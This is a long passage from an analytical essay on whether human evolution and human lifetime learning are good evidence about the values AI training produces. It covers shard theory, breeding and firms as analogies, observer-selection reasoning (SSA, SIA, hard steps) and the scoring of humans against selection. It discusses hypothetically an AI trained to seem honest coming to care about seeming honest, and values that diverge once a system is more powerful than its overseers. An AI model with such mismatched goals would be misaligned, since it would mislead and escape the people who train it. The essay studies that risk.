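*Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (Pope 2022) argued that the best evidence comes from individual people. Pope and Alex Turner developed shard theory, which Filan (2023) describes as a perspective focused on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. On this theory, a reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, and a person's values build up from many such episodes. Selection shaped those values only indirectly, through the brain's learning process and reward circuits, which produced them in a particular environment.

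Pope therefore distinguishes how genetic fitness relates to human values from how a person's rewards and experiences relate to that person's values. He thinks the relation between an AI's training rewards and its eventual values is far more like the second, because training adjusts the network itself, much as learning adjusts the brain, whereas selection affects a person's thoughts only through genes. The genome also has far fewer adjustable parts than a brain or a large neural network. How much weight these similarities deserve is disputed.

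The rest of Pope's case is mostly that the human species evolved only once, but billions of people have each had a somewhat different brain, reward system and upbringing. He counts each person as a data point. Researchers can also watch people learn and run experiments on them, while the selection pressures of the distant past are largely guesswork. Pope estimated, without much deliberation, that about 60% of our evidence on how goals relate to rewards comes from human learning, 4% from human evolution, and 36% from other sources such as economics, microbial ecology and results in machine learning. He later wrote that his weights had shifted a good deal towards machine learning.

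Billions of people provide billions of cases only for questions about people. Pope accepts that humans occupy a tiny region of the space of possible minds, but answers that the evolution of one species samples an even smaller region. He is probably right, but that doesn't show that human lives sample a large one. When a reader asked him to imagine a snake with human-level intelligence growing up in human society, Pope replied that it would probably learn to value very different things from a person with the same experiences, because its reward circuitry would differ. By his own account, then, values depend heavily on reward circuitry, which varies only slightly between humans. An AI's rewards could differ from ours much more than the snake's do, so human lifetimes must be highly correlated cases for predicting AI values.

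Human lives also share circumstances. Nearly everyone grows up among people about as powerful as themselves, and a person who could always win an argument by destroying the other side might turn out much worse. Defenders of the human evidence answer that some people with great power over others do care about them, as parents care about children and some people about animals. They also point to the variation between people. Picking the kindest person in a thousand takes only about 10 bits of selection (2^10 is 1,024), so if that person is far kinder than average, whatever makes people kind must have room to be strengthened. This argument is reasonable, and the number of people does matter for it. It suggests that kindness can vary upwards among human brains, but it can't show how the same mechanism would behave in a system much more powerful than anyone around it.

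Another reply to Pope pointed out that people differ little in ability compared with the range that evolution covers, from insects to humans. Human lifetimes therefore provide little evidence about what happens when ability rises by a large factor, as in the sharp left turn. The commenter thought evolution deserved significantly more than 4% for this reason. This is a fair point, but the animals at the bottom of that range are not general reasoners, so the part that matters most still includes only one species.

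#### Caring about what rewards point to

Pope finds the evidence from human lifetimes fairly encouraging, because people's values have a lot in common with what they found rewarding. Someone who grew up with dogs and was fond of them probably doesn't want a future without dogs, and Pope doesn't think enormous power would change that. If AI systems learn as people do, developers who reward a system for helping people could expect it to care about helping people.

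Pope adds that people do not pursue reward itself. Most people wouldn't press a button that stimulated their reward circuits as strongly as possible but also killed someone in their family, because they care about their family and not about the signal that taught them to. Pope calls this a mismatch with the outer reward, and most people would be glad of it.

The same behaviour also supports a worrying reading. People who like sweets care about sweets, and many of them buy sweeteners with no calories. They don't care what the reward system was for. Similarly, a developer who wants honesty and rewards a system for answers that seem honest to a human judge may get a system that cares about seeming honest. The developer would then face a mismatch as bad as the one between people and their genes, and the argument for this risk doesn't depend on natural selection.

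Byrnes holds roughly this position. He agrees that within-lifetime learning is the better comparison, and Pope credits him with the more detailed case for it. But he still finds it plausible that AI systems, at least the kinds he expects people to build, will end up caring about odd correlates of their training signal. He argues that even someone who had carefully designed human drives would have been surprised by modern people. He spends most of his time looking for a reward system that would produce a trustworthy AI. He thinks he is making progress but is open to the possibility that no good solution exists.

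Byrnes and Pope both accept that people love particular things and are indifferent to the purpose of their reward circuits, so they differ more in their hopes than in their evidence. Observing more people would only confirm this shared view. Miller disputes the evidence. He describes shard theory as a blank-slate view in which a few crude rewards teach people everything they want, and he thinks evolved motives are far more numerous and specific. Pope rejects the label, as his answer about the snake shows, and Byrnes says the human reward system is complicated. Byrnes tentatively guesses that a fairly complete description of the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain that drives hunger and much else, would take a few thousand lines of simplified code. If human values depend on that much inherited detail, human lifetimes have more in common with one another than Pope's count suggests.

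#### One cause behind many mismatches

Pope's last argument challenges the count from the other direction. He says that selection had next to no chance of making humans care about genetic fitness, because no ancestral human had the concept. Selection can only favour differences that exist, and people could not differ in how much they valued an idea that none of them had. Turner argues in terms of learning that if reward strengthens the thoughts that lead to it, a person who never thinks about fitness can never come to value it. Hubinger and colleagues had similarly noted that early humans could not have inferred the existence of DNA from anything they saw.

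If this is right, every species fails to aim at fitness for the same reason, so a million species provide about as much evidence as one. The human mismatch would also have been nearly certain whatever the value of q, so it would barely change anyone's beliefs about other outer processes. A language model's training text, by contrast, describes its developers' intentions, so the model at least has the concept of those intentions, though it may not come to care about them.

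One commenter doubted that selection's failure was so inevitable, because many people care a great deal about lineage, legacy and having descendants. They may have learned this from social norms, which may themselves have spread by a kind of selection. However, caring about descendants still differs from caring about the number of copies of one's genes, and few people would trade their own children for a larger number of nieces. The objection counts more against the word "never" in Turner's version than against the claim that all these mismatches have a common cause.

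### Breeds and firms

Dogs are a case of deliberate selection. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that AI training resembles breeding more than natural selection, because breeders and developers both choose the environment and decide which behaviour to reward. Over roughly ten thousand years alongside humans, dogs have developed lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, smaller adrenal glands and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and most of the breeds that do were bred for aggression. The essay calls this somewhat reassuring.

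It also considers how the result might fail at higher intelligence. A superintelligent dog might replace people with ideal owners who played with it more. Breeders produced an animal that likes human company, which in ordinary life is almost as good as one that wants what is good for humans. But these two traits could lead to completely different behaviour if the dog had the power to choose its company. So the breeding record supports the claim that a deliberate selector can get good behaviour over the range of conditions it can check, but provides little evidence about conditions beyond that range.

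Dog breeds are also closely related cases, since they all descend from wolves, which already lived in cooperative groups. Breeders changed this animal a little at a time and could discard any litter that turned out badly. Other domestic mammals are somewhat more independent cases, but people selected nearly all of them for tameness and probably kept only the species that responded well. Nobody knows how many attempts to tame other species failed. Developers of a neural network start from random numbers rather than a sociable animal, but they can correct the network on billions of examples, and gradient descent can give it concepts, such as human welfare, that no breeder could put into a genome. These differences make dogs weak evidence either way about how neural networks generalize.

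Firms are a more distant analogy to AI training, but there are far more of them. Competition tends to remove firms that lose money, yet few employees aim to maximize profit. They want a salary, interesting work and the respect of their colleagues, and a firm survives if contracts, supervision and promotion make their pursuit of those things profitable for the firm. Here too, an outer process favours one thing while the people inside it pursue others. The cases are heavily correlated, since firms all employ humans, copy one another's practices and often work under the same laws.

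Institutions may be better evidence about how to live with a mismatch than about how often one occurs. *Alignment is social* describes getting self-interested people to act in ways that are good for others as the fundamental alignment problem of human societies. Courts and contracts have had considerable success with that problem without changing what people ultimately want. But these methods work on people who fear punishment, need other people's cooperation and are not much cleverer than their supervisors. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, note that AI systems remain unconstrained by social norms and institutional structures, and that the pace, scale and opacity of their actions make them hard to supervise. A large number of well-run firms would therefore be good evidence that mismatched aims need not lead to disaster among humans, but much weaker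 evidence that the same is true of systems that human institutions do not yet constrain.

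## Observer selection effects

An observer selection effect is a bias that arises because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them. What we know of our own evolution may be biased in this way. Only a creature with general intelligence can ask how general intelligence arose, so whoever asks will find that it arose at least once, among her own ancestors. Similarly, someone who fishes with a coarse net catches only large fish, however many small ones the lake holds. Anyone who treats the human case as a random draw from all possible outer processes ignores this effect.

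### What every evolved civilization finds

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers both argued that since a blind process produced human intelligence, engineers should probably manage it before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, pointed out that this argument also needs the premise that human intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce. They compared the hypothesis of Non-hard Intelligence, under which small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to brains like ours and most planets with life develop human-level intelligence, with that of Hard Intelligence, under which evolution needs such extraordinary luck that only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life develops it.

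The inference about abilities also assumes that an outer process that selects for performance can produce general ability. Under Hard Intelligence, evolution almost never does.

If an astronomer picked a living planet at random and found a civilization on it, that would practically refute Hard Intelligence. But nobody picked Earth at random. On either hypothesis, every evolved civilization finds that evolution produced its ancestors. The probability of that observation is therefore 1 under both, and the likelihood ratio is 1. (Shulman and Bostrom also considered rerunning evolution on computers, which by their upper estimate would take far more computing power than anyone could expect to have.)

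### Reasoning from one's own existence

This calculation relies on a rule about how people should reason from the fact that they exist, and philosophers disagree about the rule. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main candidates with a story. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in separate rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in separate rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know how the experiment works, and the number on your door is 10 or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

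If you accept the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you treat yourself as a random draw from your reference class, the set of observers you count yourself among. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. You are certain to be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but have a 1% chance of being there if it landed tails. So when you learn that you are in one of those rooms, the probability of heads rises to 1/(1 + 0.01), or 100/101.

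The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Once you learn how the experiment works, you should think tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Finding yourself in the first ten rooms then favours heads by 100 to 1, which cancels the earlier shift and leaves heads and tails equally likely.

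SSA supports the claim that we cannot infer from our existence whether intelligence is hard to evolve. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, all of them come from planets where intelligence evolved, however hard that was. But SSA still lets us learn from traits that observers could have existed without. Suppose that echolocation, navigating by sound as bats do, occurs on either 1% or 100% of planets with observers, and that we think both equally likely. Since we find it on Earth, we should now think the higher figure 100 times as likely as the lower. Humans could have existed without bats, so our existence did not guarantee that we would see them. Selection could hide the difficulty of anything our existence did require, including nervous systems, complex cells and the origin of life.

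Under SIA, by contrast, our existence favours non-hard Intelligence by a factor of about 10^1000, because it would produce that many times as many planets with observers like us. Almost no evidence could outweigh this. Shulman and Bostrom write that even if all other considerations made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable, a person who accepts SIA should still happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false.

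However, SIA does not favour the hypotheses on which intelligence evolves most easily, because if intelligence arose quickly everywhere, few civilizations would appear as late as ours or see no sign of others. The Great Filter is the economist Robin Hanson's name for whatever stops dead matter from turning into civilizations that spread visibly through the universe. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) recounts his nine steps along that path. SIA favours filters that come after intelligence, such as the impossibility of travel between stars, because these leave many civilizations in our position.

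Both rules have awkward consequences. A person who accepts SIA and gives any probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that she lives in one. Shulman and Bostrom accept that some people will object to such strong conclusions on nearly a priori grounds. Under SSA, the answer depends on the reference class. If you count yourself only among people who have found themselves in the first ten rooms, learning your room number leaves the probability of heads at one half. Anyone who accepts SIA can regard general intelligence as fairly easy to evolve without looking at the details of Earth's history, but everyone else has to examine them.

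### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Observers will always find that intelligence evolved in their own ancestry, but not necessarily in other lineages. Evidence from convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve similar traits, therefore avoids much of the observer selection bias.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large central nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a food bucket out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, seem comparable to great apes in several respects. Fairly flexible brains thus evolved from wormlike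 ancestors several times, and in most of those cases their evolution played no part in our existence.

Ruling out a barrier at one stage of evolution makes it less likely that intelligence was hard to evolve overall, because it removes one of the places where the difficulty could have been. Suppose someone gives a 60% probability to intelligence being extremely hard to evolve, made up of 30% for a barrier before the first nervous systems, 20% for one between worms and crows, and 10% for one between crows and humans. If evidence from animals rules out the barrier between worms and crows, the remaining possibilities add up to 80%, of which 40 percentage points involve a barrier. The probability that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve therefore falls from 60% to 50%.

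Shulman and Bostrom caution that an octopus may behave intelligently because of a kind of brain that evolution could not have extended to human level, just as a chess program beats people at chess without being a step towards general intelligence. They also point out that the lineages share an inheritance, because nervous systems evolved only once, and that the common ancestor may have had other lucky features that nobody has noticed. Eyes, for instance, evolved many times, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins and some controlling genes that the common ancestor already had.

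The absence of other living species with human-level intelligence doesn't show that the last stretch is hard, because humans have driven many species extinct, including every other hominid in our own line, and now fill the niche of the dominant tool-user. If the first species to get there usually keeps others out, most civilizations will be the only one on their planet even where intelligence evolves fairly easily. Shulman concluded in a set of slides that one of three things must be true: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, or the step to it from crow-level or chimp-level intelligence is hard, or selection effects picked out a common ancestor whose brain was unusually easy to extend. Evidence from the animals alone cannot settle which of these is true.

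### Hard steps and the lifetime of the Earth

Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and current estimates give the planet roughly another billion habitable years. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter found it odd that the time humans took to appear was so close to the Earth's habitable lifetime, even though he took that lifetime to be 10 billion years. The Sun's ageing has nothing to do with how fast brains evolve, so the typical time for evolution to produce a civilization is probably either much shorter or much longer than a planet's habitable lifetime.

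If intelligent life typically took much less time to evolve, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it typically takes much longer than planets stay habitable, most planets run out of time, but all observers live on the lucky exceptions and find that they arrived in time, often rather late. As *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* restates the argument, we can rule out the short times, but the selection effect prevents us from ruling out the long ones. Carter concluded that civilizations like ours are rare.

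He attributed the rarity to a small number of hard steps. His later paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines a step as hard if it is unlikely to happen in the time available. The origin of life and the appearance of complex cells are common candidates.

#### Why hard steps look alike

Shulman and Bostrom borrow an illustration from Hanson. Someone has to open five locks by trial and error. The locks have one to five dials and take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Everyone who tries gets one hour for all five, and you hear only about those who succeed. In a typical success, the two easiest locks might take 18 seconds and 5 minutes, and the other three about 15, 17 and 19 minutes. You could guess which locks were easy, but you couldn't tell the 1-hour lock from the 100-hour lock. Even a lock that took a million years on average would take only 0.2 or 0.3 hours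 in the runs you heard about.

This happens because a hard lock has a tiny and constant chance of opening in any given minute. A smaller chance means fewer successes but hardly affects when in the hour they happen. Several hard steps that must occur in order are therefore spaced like points dropped at random on a line, and the time left after the last step tends to be about as long as the gaps between steps. This leftover time roughly limits the number of steps, because a planet that needed fifty would usually finish with little time left.

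The chance of completing n hard steps by time t is proportional to t^n. Among planets that finish within the habitable lifetime T, the fraction that finish by time t is therefore

(t/T)^n

Earth was about 80% of the way through its lifetime when humans appeared. If reaching that point took n hard steps, about 0.8^n of successful planets would have finished as early as ours. For seven steps that is 21%, which matches Hanson's finding. For 20 steps it is about 1%, and for 100 it is about 2 in 10 billion. Selection effects therefore cannot have given us hundreds of lucky breaks spread through our history.

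The limit is tighter for short periods. Suppose the appearance of humans was one hard step and six others fell at random over the preceding 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of those six happened in the 6 million years since our line split from that of chimpanzees is about 0.8%. Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one hard step has occurred since the split. If evolutionary difficulty is a guide to engineering difficulty, an engineer who could build something like a chimpanzee's mind should therefore expect at most one extremely difficult problem in getting from that to a human one.

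The hard-steps model limits how many hard steps there were in the evolution of intelligent life, but not how hard each was. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) argues that plants and animals may have a longer future than people had thought, which implies fewer hard steps, but it adds that intelligent life could still be extremely rare with just one.

The timing of evolutionary events also can't reveal some kinds of luck. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that nervous systems appear quickly on most planets, but that the first design to appear takes over and few designs can evolve into human intelligence. Most planets would then never produce it. The few that started with a good design would have a history with ordinary timing, so their inhabitants would see no sign of how lucky they had been.

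They conclude overall that SIA strongly supports the premise that intelligence was not hard to evolve, while SSA gives a mixed picture with "perhaps moderate support". They think this is enough to stop selection effects from crippling the argument from evolution. That was a reasonable judgement about the question they asked in 2012, whether engineers could build human-level AI. But they did not estimate how fast a trained system's abilities would spread once it had them, which is what the sharp left turn is about.

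#### Do hard steps exist at all?

Later researchers have disagreed about the model. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, combined the dates of several transitions with priors meant to assume as little as possible. They found the expected transition times probably exceed the lifetime of the Earth, perhaps by many orders of magnitude, which agrees with Carter.

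Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may have been no hard steps. People usually regard a transition as hard because it seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues give three other reasons why it could look that way:

- Other lineages may have made the same transition and died out without leaving recognizable traces. One amoeba, for example, acquired its photosynthetic machinery separately from plants about 100 million years ago, and biologists know of only three photosynthetic species in its group. If it had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would never have heard of it.
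- The first lineage to make the transition may have filled the niche and outcompeted any later arrivals.
- Its success may have destroyed the conditions that made the transition possible, as when photosynthesis filled the air with the oxygen that would have prevented life from starting again.

Carter said it was hard to think of a reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed. One proposed reason is that the Earth itself changed slowly. People cannot live for long with less than about 53 to 59% of today's oxygen, and the atmosphere did not reliably reach that level until about 400 million years ago. The air has therefore been fit for humans for only about the last 9% of Earth's history.

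Mills and colleagues do not claim to have falsified the hard-steps model. Their alternative also requires that the environmental changes were likely, and they acknowledge that unlikely geological changes would bring hard steps back in another form. They also question whether human origins were a hard step, arguing that every human ability seems to have precursors in other animals, and that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our relatives before one lineage displaced the others.

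Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, defends the model but accepts that the planet caused delays. In the original version, the last of n hard steps is expected at nT/(n + 1). If the planet needs a total delay of Δ between steps, this becomes

(nT + Δ)/(n + 1)

With a habitable lifetime of 5.7 billion years and humans appearing 80% of the way through, the original formula gives four hard steps. A delay of 1.5 billion years reduces this to between two and three. Watson suggests that the steps were oxygen-producing photosynthesis, the origin of complex cells, and the appearance of humans. He includes humans because he sees no fundamental reason a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years.

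Niche-filling does not easily answer Watson's argument, because it explains why no second technological species appeared after humans but not why none appeared before them. If such species arose easily once there was enough oxygen, we would expect the first to have appeared long before us. Perhaps some other condition was missing until recently, or perhaps earlier technological species existed and left no trace. Astronomers may eventually provide evidence about the older steps, since Watson expects them to find almost no oxygen-rich, living planets like ours, while Mills and colleagues expect such planets to be common among Earth-like planets of sufficient age. For now, the claim that outer processes easily produce general intelligence rests on SIA or on an unresolved argument about geology.

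### The ruins nobody has found

Observer selection also affects the inference about goals. Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that the rise of human intelligence was a success for natural selection because there are now so many of us. He acknowledges that selection effects weaken this argument, since if brains that stopped promoting reproduction usually drove their species extinct, and ours had done so, nobody would be here to notice. But he thinks other species that became too intelligent to reproduce would have left evidence, such as "ruins of proto pachyderm cities" or the remains of intelligent dinosaurs that suddenly died out. Since we find no such evidence, he concludes that these collapses are not common.

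This is a good kind of argument because, like the echolocation example, it uses evidence from outside our own ancestry. We can gauge its strength with a simple model. Suppose that technological species arise independently, so that the number Earth would produce before ours follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ. A share c of them collapse because they stop reproducing enough. The rest survive, and any survivor would have filled the niche and prevented us from evolving. Given that we are here, there were no earlier survivors, but there may have been collapses. The expected number of collapses is λc, so the probability of finding no ruins is e^(-λc).

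The table compares a world where collapse is rare (c = 0.1) with one where it is the rule (c = 0.9).

| Earlier species expected (λ) | Chance of no ruins if c = 0.1 | Chance of no ruins if c = 0.9 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.011 | 55 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 1.08 |

The strength of Cannell's argument depends on λ, the number of other technological species we should expect Earth to have produced. If λ is 5, the argument is powerful. If λ is 0.1, the absence of ruins is almost no evidence, because we would have expected none anyway. If the appearance of humans was a hard step, as Watson thinks, λ is probably well below 1.

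We don't know λ, and the absence of ruins is evidence about it too. Suppose someone thinks λ is equally likely to be 5 or 0.1 and, independently, that c is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. After learning that there are no ruins, she should be about 63% confident that collapse is rare, because she should also suspect that there were few species to collapse. The likelihood ratio is about 1.7, compared with 55 if she knew λ was 5. A commenter on Cannell's essay made the same point without numbers, listing three explanations for the missing extinctions: mismatches rarely ruin a species, intelligence itself is rare, or intelligent species usually move beyond biology, so that the first one ends the process. The commenter favoured a combination of the last two.

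#### Whether earlier survivors count

The argument also depends on treating the absence of earlier survivors as guaranteed. If we instead count that absence as evidence, we have observed that Earth produced no other technological species, collapsed or surviving. The probability of this is e^(-λ) whatever the value of c, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, because the missing survivors favour a high collapse rate as much as the missing ruins favour a low one.

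The choice between these calculations is a version of the choice between SSA and SIA. Someone who reasons as a random member of the class of civilizations that no earlier species displaced gets the ratios in the table. Someone who accepts SIA asks how many civilizations would be in exactly our position, and the answer is the same for both values of c, because e^(-λ) is the same. Cannell's argument is strong only if λ is large. SIA is the assumption that most strongly supports easy intelligence, but under SIA the missing ruins don't favor either value of c.

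#### Whether anyone would have found them

The model assumes that a collapsed civilization leaves ruins we would recognize. *The Silurian Hypothesis* (2018) examines whether geologists could detect an industrial civilization from millions of years ago. It finds that our own civilization will leave clear geological traces, but that in many respects they will not be very different from those of known natural events. Drawing on that work, *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) reports that all of our pollution would fit into about 1 cm of sediment, and that we would be unlikely to find artefacts or fossils of a population that lived more than 4 million years ago.

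If that is right, we can't observe most of the history Cannell relies on. Suppose we expected five technological species, spread evenly over the last 400 million years. We would then expect only 0.05 within the last 4 million years, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 55 to about 1.04. Mills and colleagues likewise think evidence of an earlier industrial civilization might be absent or hard to tell from the effects of natural causes. The limit of 4 million years may be too strict for some cases, since a species that built with stone for a million years might be easier to find than one that burned coal for three centuries. But ruins would have to last about a hundred times longer than that limit to bring the ratio back to 55. The absence of ruins is therefore weak evidence about how often mismatched goals destroy a species.

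### What the bias does not touch

For any feature of the human case, we can ask whether observers would have found it no matter what. They would have found that intelligence had evolved and that their own species had not yet died out, but not necessarily that their goals had diverged from genetic fitness. Humans who consciously pursued fitness, as in the world Mowshowitz imagines, could also have become scientists and asked where they came from.

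The safest claim is that selection can produce a mind with goals other than the one it favoured. Human evolution did so, even if it was a one-in-10^1000 accident. This shows that the outcome is possible regardless of how we came to observe it, just as a lottery winner proves that people can win however we heard of her.

The selection effect does not weaken the frequency claim either, and may strengthen it. Before accounting for selection, the human mismatch favoured a mismatch rate of 90% over one of 50% by 1.8 to 1. Suppose that half of all mismatched species destroy themselves before any of their members raise the question. Mismatched species are then under-represented among observers. Under SSA, with all surviving species in the reference class and equal in size, this lowers the probability of observing a mismatch by a larger proportion if the rate is 50% than if it is 90%, so the ratio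 rises to about 2.5 to 1. Under SIA it stays at 1.8 to 1. Neither ratio is strong evidence.

Observer selection affects the magnitude claim much more. Observers can find only those mismatches that their species has survived so far, so the human case would look fairly mild even if most mismatches were ruinous. Cannell's appeal to the large human population is subject to this bias. A species whose falling birth rate will drive it extinct in a thousand years can still have a large population today, so ours rules out only a mismatch that ruins a species quickly. Cannell is right that predictions of our extinction are not evidence yet, but the lack of an extinction so far is not much evidence either, because nobody would be left to observe a completed one.

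Some of what we know about human abilities was also guaranteed. Anyone who can ask about general intelligence belongs to a species whose abilities have spread well beyond finding food, since the question requires language and some science. But the spread was not guaranteed to be fast, because a civilization that took ten million years to get from stone tools to rockets could also have observed its own history.

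## Choosing which feature of evolution stands for which feature of training

Anyone who uses the human case as evidence must first decide which part of evolution corresponds to the loss function, which part corresponds to the trained network, and what corresponds to the change of conditions after training. Even the usual description, that selection favoured one thing and people pursue another, depends on a set of such decisions, called a mapping. People who agree on the facts about genes, condoms and world population have used different mappings to conclude that humans are a failure of selection, that they are its greatest success, and that selection had no target for them to miss.

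### What selection favours

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell assumes that selection favours something like the number of copies of the genes that define humans. A commenter replied that all selection does is spread genes that increase their relative frequency in the breeding population. The two measures usually rise together, but the commenter used a hypothetical pair of genes to show how the measures can diverge.

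Animals that carry gene A reproduce slightly more than animals without it, but every copy of A makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. Gene B does the reverse, slightly reducing its carriers' reproduction relative to other animals while increasing the species' reproduction overall.

As a made-up example, suppose the animals are asexual, so one offspring each keeps the population steady. An animal without A leaves 1.1 offspring when A is absent, and this number falls as A spreads, ending 20% lower when every animal has A. Carriers always leave 5% more offspring than non-carriers, so A climbs from 1% of the population to 99% in about 190 generations. Once A passes 58%, animals leave fewer than one offspring on average and the population starts to shrink. When every animal has A, each leaves about 0.92 offspring, and a population of a million would die out in about 175 generations.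 If B has the opposite effects, each animal would leave about 1.25 offspring when all of them have B, but B disappears because its carriers always leave 5% fewer than non-carriers.

The commenter added that this holds when the niche has a fixed capacity. While a species still has room to grow, selection comes closer to increasing the number of copies, but the species soon fills the space. Cannell replied that species, like genes, replicate. A gene like A can fail in the long run because the populations that carry it die out, and organisms have evolved defences against transposons (stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome) and other selfish genes. The commenter answered that nearly all selection happens among genes within one population. Most biologists would agree, since groups die out and split much less often than individuals die and reproduce.

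Relative frequency gives strange results too. Another commenter pointed out that a gene that cut a population from a million to ten, while spreading to all ten survivors, would get a perfect score. A childless person can do badly on this measure, but humanity as a whole can't do well or badly, because human genes always make up the whole human gene pool.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* proposes heritable traits as the target. "Gene" can mean a stretch of DNA or a unit of inheritance, and the essay argues that selection acts on the unit of inheritance. Organisms could make spare copies of their DNA using very few resources, but they generally don't, and human red blood cells discard their nuclei. Extra copies don't help an organism unless they produce descendants with its traits. Yudkowsky and Soares have written that people may care about passing on some of their traits but not about their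 genes specifically. On the essay's definition, however, caring about one's genes mostly means caring about passing on one's traits, so many people partly want what selection favours.

Kaj Sotala, a writer on psychology and AI, argues that selection has no single target. Dark peppered moths were rare in England until soot blackened the cities and dark colouring became the better camouflage. When the air grew cleaner, pale moths took over again. Sotala describes this as selection for pale moths, then for dark ones, then for pale ones again. He thinks fitness only measures how strongly selection favours a trait at the time.

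He illustrates this with a breeder who likes pale moths. Out of 100 moths, the breeder lets all 36 of the palest reproduce, along with three quarters of the 48 intermediate ones and half of the 16 dark ones. If each chosen moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, the 120 copies of the gene for paleness become 5,400, and the 80 copies of the gene for darkness become 2,600. The fitnesses of the two genes are therefore 45 and 32.5. The breeder wants pale moths, so it would be odd to say that the breeder was aiming at high fitness. The fitnesses measure how much the breeder's preference helps each gene.

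If selection favours particular traits, we should ask whether people still pursue the things it made them care about. Sotala thinks they mostly do. For example, they look after their children and get jealous of rivals. He considers contraception a poor counterexample, because people limited their families through infanticide and neglect long before they had modern methods. Farmers, who needed children to work, had larger families than foragers, for whom children were a burden. On his account, people have always weighed children against other things. Sotala offers the human case as weak evidence that an AI trained on one constant criterion might keep its goals even better.

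This mapping makes a mismatch hard to find whatever happens. If the target is the mixture of drives that selection left people with, people will match it as long as they keep those drives. Similarly, a developer could list every habit a network picked up in training and call them the goal. AI training is also less constant than Sotala suggests. The loss formula stays the same, but one batch of examples favours correct computer code and the next favours a polite refusal, much as soot and clean air favoured different moths.

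Even with a complete record of evolution, we could not tell which definition of its objective is right. One of Cannell's critics noted that life's history so far is what we would expect from a process that rewards copies of DNA molecules, but also from one that counts copies in accurate simulations, or copies in any format that works like DNA. Moving human minds onto computers would be a great success by some of these objectives and a total failure by others. Cannell answered that nothing of the kind has happened, so it isn't evidence. He is right, but because it hasn't happened, the evidence can't show which of these objectives humans have been serving.

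AI developers write a loss function for a purpose, and a system can fail to pursue the loss or fail to serve the purpose. Natural selection has a measure of success, fitness, but no purpose behind it. Cannell compares fitness with humanity's goals for AI, whereas Hubinger and colleagues compare it with the training objective. A system that pursued a badly chosen loss exactly would be a disaster under Cannell's comparison, but Hubinger and colleagues' comparison would not count it as a mismatch.

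### How to score humans

Even with an agreed definition, people still need a way to measure how well humans do. Soares looks at what people want, and by that measure humans do badly. Cannell calls this the "naive engineer fallacy", meaning criticizing a detail of a design while ignoring its results. He thinks a brain that consciously calculated its fitness would probably have been a worse design.

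Cannell instead scores the whole species, and puts humans above 10,000 if a typical great ape species scores 1. This roughly fits the population figures, since there are about eight billion people and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. Another commenter suggested measuring success by total body mass, which would put humans behind only cattle, whose numbers are high because people breed them for food. Such scores leave out why a species' genes have done well, which for cattle has more to do with what their owners want than with what cattle want.

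The evidence from births per woman is more mixed. The same commenter put the world average at 2.3, slightly above the 2.1 or so that keeps a population stable, and noted that many developed countries are below this replacement level. Replacement is also a low standard, since some farming communities have averaged eight or more children per woman, and people in rich countries could feed eight children more easily than those farmers could. Someone replying to *The Evolution Argument Sucks* said that we are doing much better than chance and much worse than the optimum, and that whether to call this aligned is a matter of interpretation. We can easily imagine people who do worse because they care nothing for their children, or better because men spend their life savings to donate sperm.

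Low birth rates may also be temporary. The commenter who gave the figure of 2.3 expects selection to correct the error as groups with few children dwindle and groups with more replace them. Another replied that the people with the most freedom to choose their family size choose small families. He added that selection may never correct the error if culture and technology keep changing faster than it can respond.

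The commenter who invented genes A and B accused Cannell of choosing his score after seeing the result. If someone runs a large search, picks an extreme outcome and then claims the search was for that outcome, nothing will count as a mismatch. Cannell replied that humans succeed on any reasonable measure, so the choice doesn't matter. But it does matter if we score people by their aims, by how many children they have compared with how many they could have, or by how much they increase their own genes' share of the population.

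The right score for an AI depends on how much harm one failure would do. Cannell points out that many individuals fail to reproduce without harming the species, and that such failures are part of how selection explores. A population score would suit a developer who can safely discard faulty systems. But Yudkowsky and Soares fear a single very capable system that nobody could discard, and a thousand well-behaved systems would not make up for it. Their argument needs a score for individual minds, which the size of the human population doesn't provide.

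### Genome or brain

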